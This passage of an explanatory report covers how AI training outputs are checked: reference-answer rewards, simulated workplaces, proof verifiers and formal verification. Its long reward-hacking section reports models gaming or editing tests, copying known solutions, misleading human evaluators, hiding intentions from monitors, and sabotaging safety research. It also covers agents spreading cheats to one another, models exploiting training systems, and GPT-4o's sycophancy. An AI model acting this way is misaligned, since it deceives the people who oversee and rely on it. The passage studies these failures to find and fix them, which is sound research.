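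RLPR also subtracts the probability the model assigned to the reference answer before reasoning, so that it doesn't reward useless reasoning on easy questions. Across seven tests, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 40.9 to 53.6, compared with 52.0 for a model verifier and 52.6 for rule-based checks. Its lead over rule-based checks was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, at 42.3 to 38.5.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to long answers such as mathematical proofs. Its method, JEPO, uses the logarithm of the reference answer's probability and also trains the model directly on the reference text. JEPO matched RLVR on ordinary maths problems and did better on data that included proofs, much of which RLVR can't use. But the tests measured how closely the output matched the reference and how probable the reference became, so a valid proof by another route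 could score poorly on both.

Zhou and colleagues also criticise the direct training on reference text. If the model's reasoning ends with 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, JEPO still trains the model to write "6" after that reasoning. VeriFree gives this part of the update less weight when the reference answer is unlikely given the reasoning.

All these methods assume the reference answer is correct and don't check the reasoning. For a memo on the minimum wage, the reference would be one economist's memo, and a model rewarded for making that text probable would learn the economist's views, phrasing and any mistakes.

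### Converting the task

#### Questions from ordinary text

Medical textbooks and security reports contain much knowledge but few questions with marked answers. In *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) turned such text into multiple-choice questions. A language model picks a passage that makes sense on its own and copies a phrase from it. A program confirms that the exact phrase appears in the passage and replaces it with a blank. The language model then writes plausible wrong options. For example, a question made from the sentence "Iron deficiency usually produces small, pale red blood cells" might have a blank in place of "small, pale" and offer "large, dark" as a wrong option.

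Checking the answer then takes a fraction of a second. Adding English medical questions of this kind to a general training mixture raised Llama-3.2-3B's average score on English medical tests from 51.7% to 56.6%, but raised Qwen2.5-3B's only from 51.4% to 52.2%. Park and colleagues mainly wanted to improve performance in other languages, so they also mixed English and a second language within the same question. In cybersecurity, this raised one model's average score in Korean from 50.2% to 61.5%.

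The program checks whether an answer matches what the author wrote, but not whether what the author wrote is true. One of the "wrong" options might also fit the blank. The tests were also multiple choice, so the gains are weak evidence of how the model would respond to a patient without five options to choose from.

#### Simulated workplaces

A simulated workplace tests more of the job. For example, a model might have to turn a list of sales into a table of revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program. An automated grader then compares the table with a reference solution. Developers call the simulated software an environment, and each task in it has its own instructions and grader.

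Companies now buy many of these environments. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, collected prices from 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers around the beginning of 2026. The table also includes an estimate from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI and chip industries.

| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website (SemiAnalysis) | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
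| One task with its grader | Usually $200–2,000; rarely $20,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites, and counts more than 35 companies that sell environments. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, so environments were still a much smaller expense than computing.

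The grader costs almost nothing to run, but the price of the task can make each check expensive, so the savings depend heavily on reusing tasks. If every question in the moderately large training run described earlier were a new $1,000 task, the tasks would cost $128 million, or $62.50 per attempt, which is more than the $50 assumed earlier for a specialist's check. Using each task ten times would reduce the cost to $6.25 per attempt.

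Suppliers argue that a cheap task can waste more money than it saves. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* forecast that developers would soon spend a few thousand dollars of compute on each task. At that rate, a bad $200 task could waste ten times its price. Mechanize sells tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the basic argument is sound.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said quality was the main difficulty. Graders needed many revisions before models stopped finding ways to cheat. Tasks also had to be hard but possible, and several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on at least 2–3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, the developer can't tell whether the task is too hard or broken, unless another person solves it. One researcher complained that many of the copied websites were too buggy to be useful.

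Even a good simulation checks only the success criteria its designers wrote down. A revenue table may match the reference solution even though the manager needed profits. In a real office, a colleague might point this out, or a mistake might upset a customer months later, but the simulation's grader scores the work as soon as the task ends.

### Grading written proofs

Mathematicians normally write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check directly. An expert can grade such a proof, but this may take hours. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary language and without tools. Three former medallists graded the proofs and agreed on a score of 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

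Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, presented the result as progress on tasks that are hard to verify, because the proofs were pages long and took experts hours to grade. Sceptics replied that proofs are a special case. In principle, anyone can translate a proof into a formal language and have a program check it, so each proof has a definite standard of correctness that training could teach a model to apply. AlphaProof, a specialised system, had already solved Olympiad problems, and the sceptics were more interested in whether AI could act sensibly in messy real situations. OpenAI also hadn't explained its method, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the skill came from a general technique or from practice on proofs.

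Brown's claim is reasonable if "hard to verify" means harder than comparing two numbers. OpenAI's earlier models were much better at problems with numerical answers than at proofs. The result is weak evidence about the minimum-wage memo, though, because experts nearly always agree about an Olympiad proof after a few hours, while economists may still disagree about the minimum wage after years of study.

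#### Training a model to find faults

Four months later, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) showed more clearly how such training can work. Mathematicians marked a sample of AI-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, or 0 for a fatal flaw. The team then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its mark. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between the predicted and actual marks, so predicting 0.5 for a proof marked 0 earned 0.5.

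The verifier could earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right mark and justifying it with nonexistent faults. The team therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the mark. After they added its verdict to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted marks as accurately as before.

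The verifier's marks then served as the reward for a model that writes proofs. This model also had to assess its own proof:

reward = 0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

The accuracy term combines how accurately the model marked its own proof with how well it justified that mark. A perfect proof with a perfect self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model marks it as worthless and explains why, but nothing if the model marks it as perfect. This gives the model an incentive to find and fix faults before it finishes.

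As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder for people to find. In the last two rounds of training, the team stopped using people to mark new proofs and had the verifier analyze each proof repeatedly instead. If enough analyses found a fault that the meta-verifier confirmed, the proof got the lowest mark those analyses had given. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof got a mark of 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

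The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs. The scores required a large search, which started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked every proof 64 times, and went through up to 16 rounds of improvement.

Passing 64 checks doesn't guarantee that a proof is right. The same model wrote and checked the proofs in this search, so all 64 checks could miss the same fault. If the training labels miss such a fault, a proof containing it gets full marks and training makes the fault more common. Mathematicians can at least look for these faults by translating some of the accepted proofs into Lean, but economists have no equivalent check for an argument that 64 model judges have approved.

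### Proving that software cannot crash

For software, AI can replace a limited set of tests with a formal proof that covers every allowed input. Such proofs used to be too expensive for most programs. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the example of seL4, the small central part of an operating system. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to verify 8,700 lines of code.

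Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that language models are well suited to writing proofs, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Anthropic and the company Theorem tested the idea on 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In each search, a small test program passes the inputs to the library. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would finish on any input smaller than 64 megabytes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026)). The proofs cover the compiled code, which is what a computer runs, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

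According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. This is good evidence that the proofs add something to testing, because OSS-Fuzz is meant to find crashes in these libraries.

The seL4 proof shows that the software does what its specification requires, while Claude's proofs show only that certain programs don't fail in certain ways, so an image library that displayed every photograph upside down could pass. Claude's proofs also don't cover any part of a library that the test programs never use, and they depend on an accurate mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

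*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) concludes that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about the technology but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that verified systems can still have bugs. "Never crashes" is an unusually easy requirement to specify because it means much the same for every program. For a hospital's scheduling software, somebody would have to define a fair waiting list before Claude could prove that the program produces one.

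## Reward hacking: what training exploits when a check is weak

A formal proof covers only the properties that somebody specified, and ordinary tests and rubrics leave out much more. Suppose a model attempts a programming task 1,000 times. It solves the task in 10 attempts, passes in another 20 only because of a flaw in the tests, and fails in the other 970. All 30 passing attempts earn the same reward, so training reinforces exploiting the flaw twice as often as solving the task.

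Random errors have a much weaker effect than a flaw that attempts can exploit consistently. If the tests had passed 20 of the 990 wrong answers by chance, any particular wrong method would still fail about 98% of the time. Attempts that use the flaw pass every time, so they earn the same reward as correct answers, and training does not favor the real solutions over them.

Now suppose training makes both real successes and false passes 50 times as common relative to failures. The ratio of real successes to false passes to failures goes from 10:20:970 to 500:1,000:970. The pass rate rises from 3% to 61%, but the real success rate rises only from 1% to 20%. The model has improved, but a developer who watched only the reward would overestimate its success rate by a factor of three. If every attempt eventually passes, two-thirds will be false passes, and learning will stop because all the rewards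 will be equal.

Training on many tasks further favors exploiting the flaw, because one trick may work on all of them, while each task needs its own solution. If a task is too hard for the model to solve, only attempts that use the trick earn a reward.

### Gaming tests

A model games a test when it gets a program to pass without making the program do what the task requires. It might alter the tests, tailor the program to the cases they cover, or look up an answer left within reach. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing tests to contradict the written instructions and telling models to follow the instructions. An honest solution would fail these tests, so any pass counted as cheating.

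When a task's tests contained a single wrong expected value, so that no honest solution could pass, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, which involve whole software projects, but on only 2.9% of short problems from LiveCodeBench. These rates overstate how often GPT-5 would cheat in ordinary work, because they cover only such impossible tasks. They are more relevant to training, where developers deliberately include tasks that the model usually fails.

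Zhong and colleagues also tried several remedies. The table gives results for tasks whose tests contradicted each other.

| Remedy | Model and tasks | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | o3, LiveCodeBench | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
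| Option to stop and call for a person | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several | Average of all models, SWE-bench | 38% | 33% |

Hiding the tests cut successful cheating on the SWE-bench tasks to nearly zero, but the models then did worse on the ordinary version of the benchmark. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their performance on the ordinary version and prevented them from editing the tests, which was the main way Claude Opus 4.1 cheated. They could still tailor a program to the tests.

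Instructing models not to reward-hack has had mixed results. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 experiment in which METR varied the prompt on one task. OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when the prompt asked o3 to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. All the figures are multiples of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 attempts per prompt, and the differences could be due to chance.

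The strictest *ImpossibleBench* prompt had a much larger effect on the same model. It told the model to stop and explain which tests were wrong instead of cheating. That alternative may be why it worked better, although the tasks also differed.

#### Measurements from 2026

Newer models still often gamed tests. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward-hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a set of METR tasks. In June, the coding company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro. The reviewer judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had found a known solution instead of working one out. METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

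These rates aren't comparable, because the first is a share of all attempts and the others are shares of successes. A model that copied an answer might still have been able to solve the task itself. But a benchmark score that includes many copied answers is poor evidence that a model can solve problems nobody has solved yet.

Findings differ on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally did, except among OpenAI's GPT models, but on a benchmark called SpecBench, more capable models hacked rewards less. A better programmer needs to cheat less often but can also find subtler ways to do it. Rogero cites another benchmark on which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions.

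Comparing the same model before and after training gives better evidence about what reinforcement learning contributes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes this comparison for four pairs of open models in eight settings, five of which don't involve coding. In one setting, a customer-service agent had to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers measured whether it withheld the link more often from angry customers.

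The trained model exploited its instructions more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The rate rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase reflects greater ability, since some untrained models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Letting a model abandon an impossible task, or telling it not to use a particular exploit, substantially reduced the exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

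Developers can also have a second model look for cheating. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of it on the short LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Using a monitor's verdict as part of the reward is riskier, because training can then exploit the monitor too. Rogero describes an OpenAI experiment in which models trained this way learned to keep their intentions out of their written reasoning while continuing to cheat.

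#### Misbehaviour beyond the tests

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to game tests could also change how a model behaves in other situations. According to Rogero, the model became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. RLHF removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only casual conversations could have concluded that the problem was gone.

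Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that exploits a test is then following instructions, so rewarding the exploit doesn't also reward disobedience. The method doesn't repair the tests, but it can help developers find the ones that need it. Rogero notes that researchers don't have a good understanding of why it works, and that later experiments have found gaps. Anthropic recommends it as one safeguard among several.

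### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also learn a trick from one another without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents *ImpossibleBench* problems, each with one wrong test. The instructions forbade cheating and allowed the agents to abandon the task. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone.

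Agents working in teams could read a record of their teammates' code submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Some agents cheated without an example to copy. When the team instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. In a separate comparison, adding this sentence alone raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68. The agents may have taken it as permission. In their written reasoning, they often gave acceptance as a reason to copy, though such explanations can leave out a model's real reasons.

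Rejecting cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the code cheated. A rejected cheat earns nothing, but other agents can still read it and learn how to pass the test. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. After a warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted. A second warning stopped nearly all the remaining cheating when the cheat was unlabeled.

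Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended on the task.

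The models' weights didn't change during these experiments, so the agents were responding to what they had just read. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. The effect could last longer if a developer trained a model on the accepted work, but Vaid didn't test this.

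A Google DeepMind experiment shows that even formal proofs need a secure checker. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a gap in the program that screened the agents' Lean submissions. One agent found that it could leave a theorem's text unchanged but give it a trivial meaning. The system added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick.

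The agents had solved 37 problems without cheating before this, and the remaining 34 passed within 27 minutes, according to tbreak. About 24% of the agents tried to expose or resist the cheating but had no tools to stop it. The flaw was a form of the wrong-statement problem, so comparing each compiled theorem with the intended one, as Lean's users did for the Riemann hypothesis, should catch it.

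### Pushing too hard on a reward model

Reward models have flaws too, but these are harder to find because the models aren't written down as tests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising answers too heavily against one. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then selected or trained for answers that a smaller model scored highly, and checked how the gold model scored them.

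They measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π<sub>0</sub>(y) is the starting model's probability of writing answer y, and π(y) is the probability after optimization, then

KL = average of log(π(y)/π<sub>0</sub>(y))

where the average is over answers from the optimized model. The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model favours answers that used to be rare. The formulas use its square root, d = √KL.

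The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The gold score, measured relative to the starting model, followed

R(d) = d(a − bd)

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the reward model. At first the score rises almost in proportion to d, but the bd term gradually takes over. The slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). At twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared.

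For best-of-n sampling, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers would reduce the gain to 0.66, even though the smaller reward model would score the chosen answer higher.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found a different curve:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

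This formula doesn't hold very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope. The true score peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and its gain there is bd. Larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a, so training could go further before the true score fell.

Random noise doesn't explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean will, on average, be 1 point above the mean in true quality, because noise accounts for half of its lead. Choosing higher-scoring answers therefore improves quality by less than the gain in score, but never reduces it.

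A decline requires errors that get worse as the answers become more unusual. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the human comparisons, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. It will then give high scores to answers far longer than any in its training data, even when readers would prefer shorter ones. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error caused most of the decline they measured.

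#### Remedies and later results

Training reward models on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Many developers penalize a model for moving away from its starting point during training. This penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting point.

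Fresh human judgements may do more. Suppose developers split the same total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay constant and the distances add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

The last term is the benefit of the new judgements. Four stages would raise the gain at the original peak from bd to bd(1 + log 4), about 2.4 times as much. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it. It must fail eventually, because otherwise developers could raise the score without limit by adding stages.

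Later work found the same problem in methods that train directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods. A simple quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the logarithm may have no deep significance. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

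Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much human data limits the possible gain. Let K be the largest KL divergence that the developer allows, M the number of comparisons, p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request, and σ the spread in their quality. For large M, the best possible gain is roughly

σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)})

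The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is much larger than log(pM), the model moves further than the data can justify and risks over-optimization. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about a quarter. A curve of this form closely fitted the results of experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

Aouad and colleagues also cite work that reduced over-optimization by combining several reward models or scoring uncertain answers cautiously. These methods help most when the models make different mistakes. If all of them learned from people who prefer confident answers, combining them won't remove that preference.

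### Answers that convince people but aren't correct

Unlike the gold model in these experiments, which is right by definition, human evaluators can make mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes these mistakes more common. They used programming problems and questions about long passages, both with independently established answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage or ten to judge a program, and could earn more for correct judgements.

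For the passage questions, the researchers trained one model with a reward based on judgements of similar answers, and another with a general reward based on people's preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators relied mainly on a few simple tests of their own. The false-pass rates below are the shares of wrong answers that evaluators accepted.

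| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False-pass rate before | False-pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending more time on them and writing more tests. Before training, wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some passed every test the evaluator wrote, and the code was harder to read. On the passage questions, the trained model invented more persuasive evidence and contradicted itself less often.

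Training with the correct answers as the reward made the model more often correct and far less likely to mislead evaluators, so the flawed reward was probably the main cause. That remedy requires an answer key, which most of the work people have to judge doesn't have. A detector that reads a model's internal activity did no better than chance here, although it had been almost perfect at identifying bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it.

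The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were short. An expert with a whole day might have caught more errors. But RLHF needs many judgements, so developers often rely on quick ones like these.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that showed how a reward based on users' approval can go wrong in a widely used product. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

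The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If the ratings get half the weight of the main reward, the honest answer still scores 0.05 higher overall. If they get equal weight, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher. Adding a second reward can therefore cause a failure that the main reward alone would have prevented.

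OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it after positive user trials. Those trials were a weak safeguard because they also measured whether users liked the answers. A separate test for sycophancy would have been more useful, as would giving more weight to the testers' doubts.

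Withdrawing the update removed the immediate problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change training and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to steer the model away from sycophancy.

### Gaming model judges and rubrics

Model judges are cheaper than people, but training can exploit their preferences in the same way. Rogero describes a 2026 case in which OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality. It gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the trained models mentioned them more. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train new models, which spread the habit further. A reward model's slight preference for overconfident medical advice would be much harder to notice than a preference for goblins.

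Models can also learn to favour a grader's preferences over a user's. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave versions of o3 different beliefs about what users and graders preferred, then tested which preference the models followed when the two conflicted. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader's, and increasingly so as training went on. Improving one rubric wouldn't remove this tendency, because it could reappear with the next grader.

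With partial credit, a serious omission can lower the score only slightly. The smaller judge that Dash and colleagues tested passed 87% of the items an answer met and 28% of those it missed. With that judge, an answer that meets all five items on a checklist scores 0.87 on average, and an answer that misses one scores (4 × 0.87 + 0.28)/5, or about 0.75. That difference of 0.12 is a weak penalty if the missing item is a warning about a lethal dose.

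Dash and colleagues give a condition under which a checklist is guaranteed to produce a more accurate update than a single verdict when an answer has failed. Let f be the false-pass rate for single verdicts, t′ and f′ the true-pass and false-pass rates for individual items, s the share of items the answer meets, and K the number of items. If the judge's errors on different items are independent, the condition is

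(f′ + (t′ − f′)s)² + 1/(4K) ≤ f

For an answer that misses one of five items, the left side is about 0.62, so the guarantee applies only if single verdicts would pass at least 62% of such failures. For an answer that misses all five, the left side is about 0.13. Checklists are therefore much safer for rejecting terrible answers than for catching a single serious mistake in an otherwise good one. Making the essential items compulsory would help if the judge can assess them reliably.

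Dash and colleagues also suggest that a model may be most overconfident about the kinds of answers it produces most easily, which would be one reason models are poor judges of their own work. A judge that looks accurate on a fixed set of examples may therefore be much less accurate on the answers it grades during training.

### Finding and repairing the flaws

Test-gaming is usually the easier problem to find. In the example of 1,000 attempts, a specialist paid an illustrative $50 per program could read all 30 accepted programs for $1,500 and would find that 20 were false passes. A corrected test could then check every later attempt at almost no extra cost.

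Even tasks built by evaluation specialists can need many repairs. When METR updated its time-horizon tasks in January 2026, it changed the definitions of 40 of the original 170 and removed another 15, nearly a third in total. It usually did so because a task had a confusing description or scoring errors, or was easy to reward-hack.

Closing one loophole may also lead a model to another. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some actions that helped agents find existing solutions, the agents tried other commands. At OpenAI, agents in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months before the company noticed in July 2026. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and continued training, and within days the agents found a new way to misuse the system. Better tests alone can't solve this, because the agents were exploiting the computers around the task.

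Flaws in human judgement are harder to find by reading accepted answers, because the reader may make the same mistake as the original evaluator. Wen and colleagues needed independently established answers and 150 hours of human evaluation to measure the problem. Training a new reward model to fix it is also expensive. Gao and colleagues needed roughly 2,000 comparisons before a reward model did much better than chance, and at $50 each, that many would cost $100,000. If the same hurried evaluators made the comparisons, the new reward model would learn the same mistakes.

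The sycophancy in one version of GPT-4o was unusually easy to detect for a failure of this kind, because users could recognise flattery as soon as they read it. Flattery would be harder to spot in a minimum-wage memo for a governor that used the neighbouring state whose figures support the governor's plan, and the governor might well give the memo a thumbs up.

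## AI research as a mixed case

AI research includes both work that is cheap to check and work that isn't. Suppose a researcher thinks a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers) will make training faster. The researcher can train one small model with the old optimizer and another with the new one, then compare their prediction errors on text that neither has seen. The optimizer whose model has the lower error did better in this test, so nobody has to judge the result. At an illustrative $3 an hour for each processor, two one-hour runs, each on eight processors, would cost $48 in total.

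The company then has to decide whether to use the new optimizer for its next large model, which might cost $100 million to train. It also has to judge whether a method that stops today's models from cheating will still work on the larger model, which doesn't exist yet.

### Pretraining loss

The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is its pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

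loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>

where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability for token i and N is the number of tokens. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, its loss is (0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30)/3, or 1.07. Raising the last probability to 0.2 would cut the loss to 0.84. The text is its own answer key, so a check costs only the computing time the model needs to read it. Few measures meet Wei's five conditions so well.

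*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own code before reinforcement learning. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

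In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Getting from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

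The calculation doesn't explain why loss fell faster. AI may have helped, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that ordinary human research and unused computing power could have produced a sudden drop. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this explanation is right, the new rate might not last.

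The record also has technical weaknesses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits the test set is small, and that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. The figures may not correct for GPT-4o's new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later acceleration look larger. The tokenizer change couldn't easily explain the drop in 2026, since GPT-4o came out in 2024.

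More basically, loss misses much of what makes a model useful. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Mowshowitz points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models, capability scores at a fixed loss still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores (95% interval: 35% to 75%).

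The reverse mismatch also occurs, since OpenAI's losses show a break that does not appear in two capability indexes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Researchers can therefore measure loss to two decimal places and still be unsure how much better a model has become.

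### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure the pace of progress inside a company. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR published the results on 5 November, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises them. The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares progress since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

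| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
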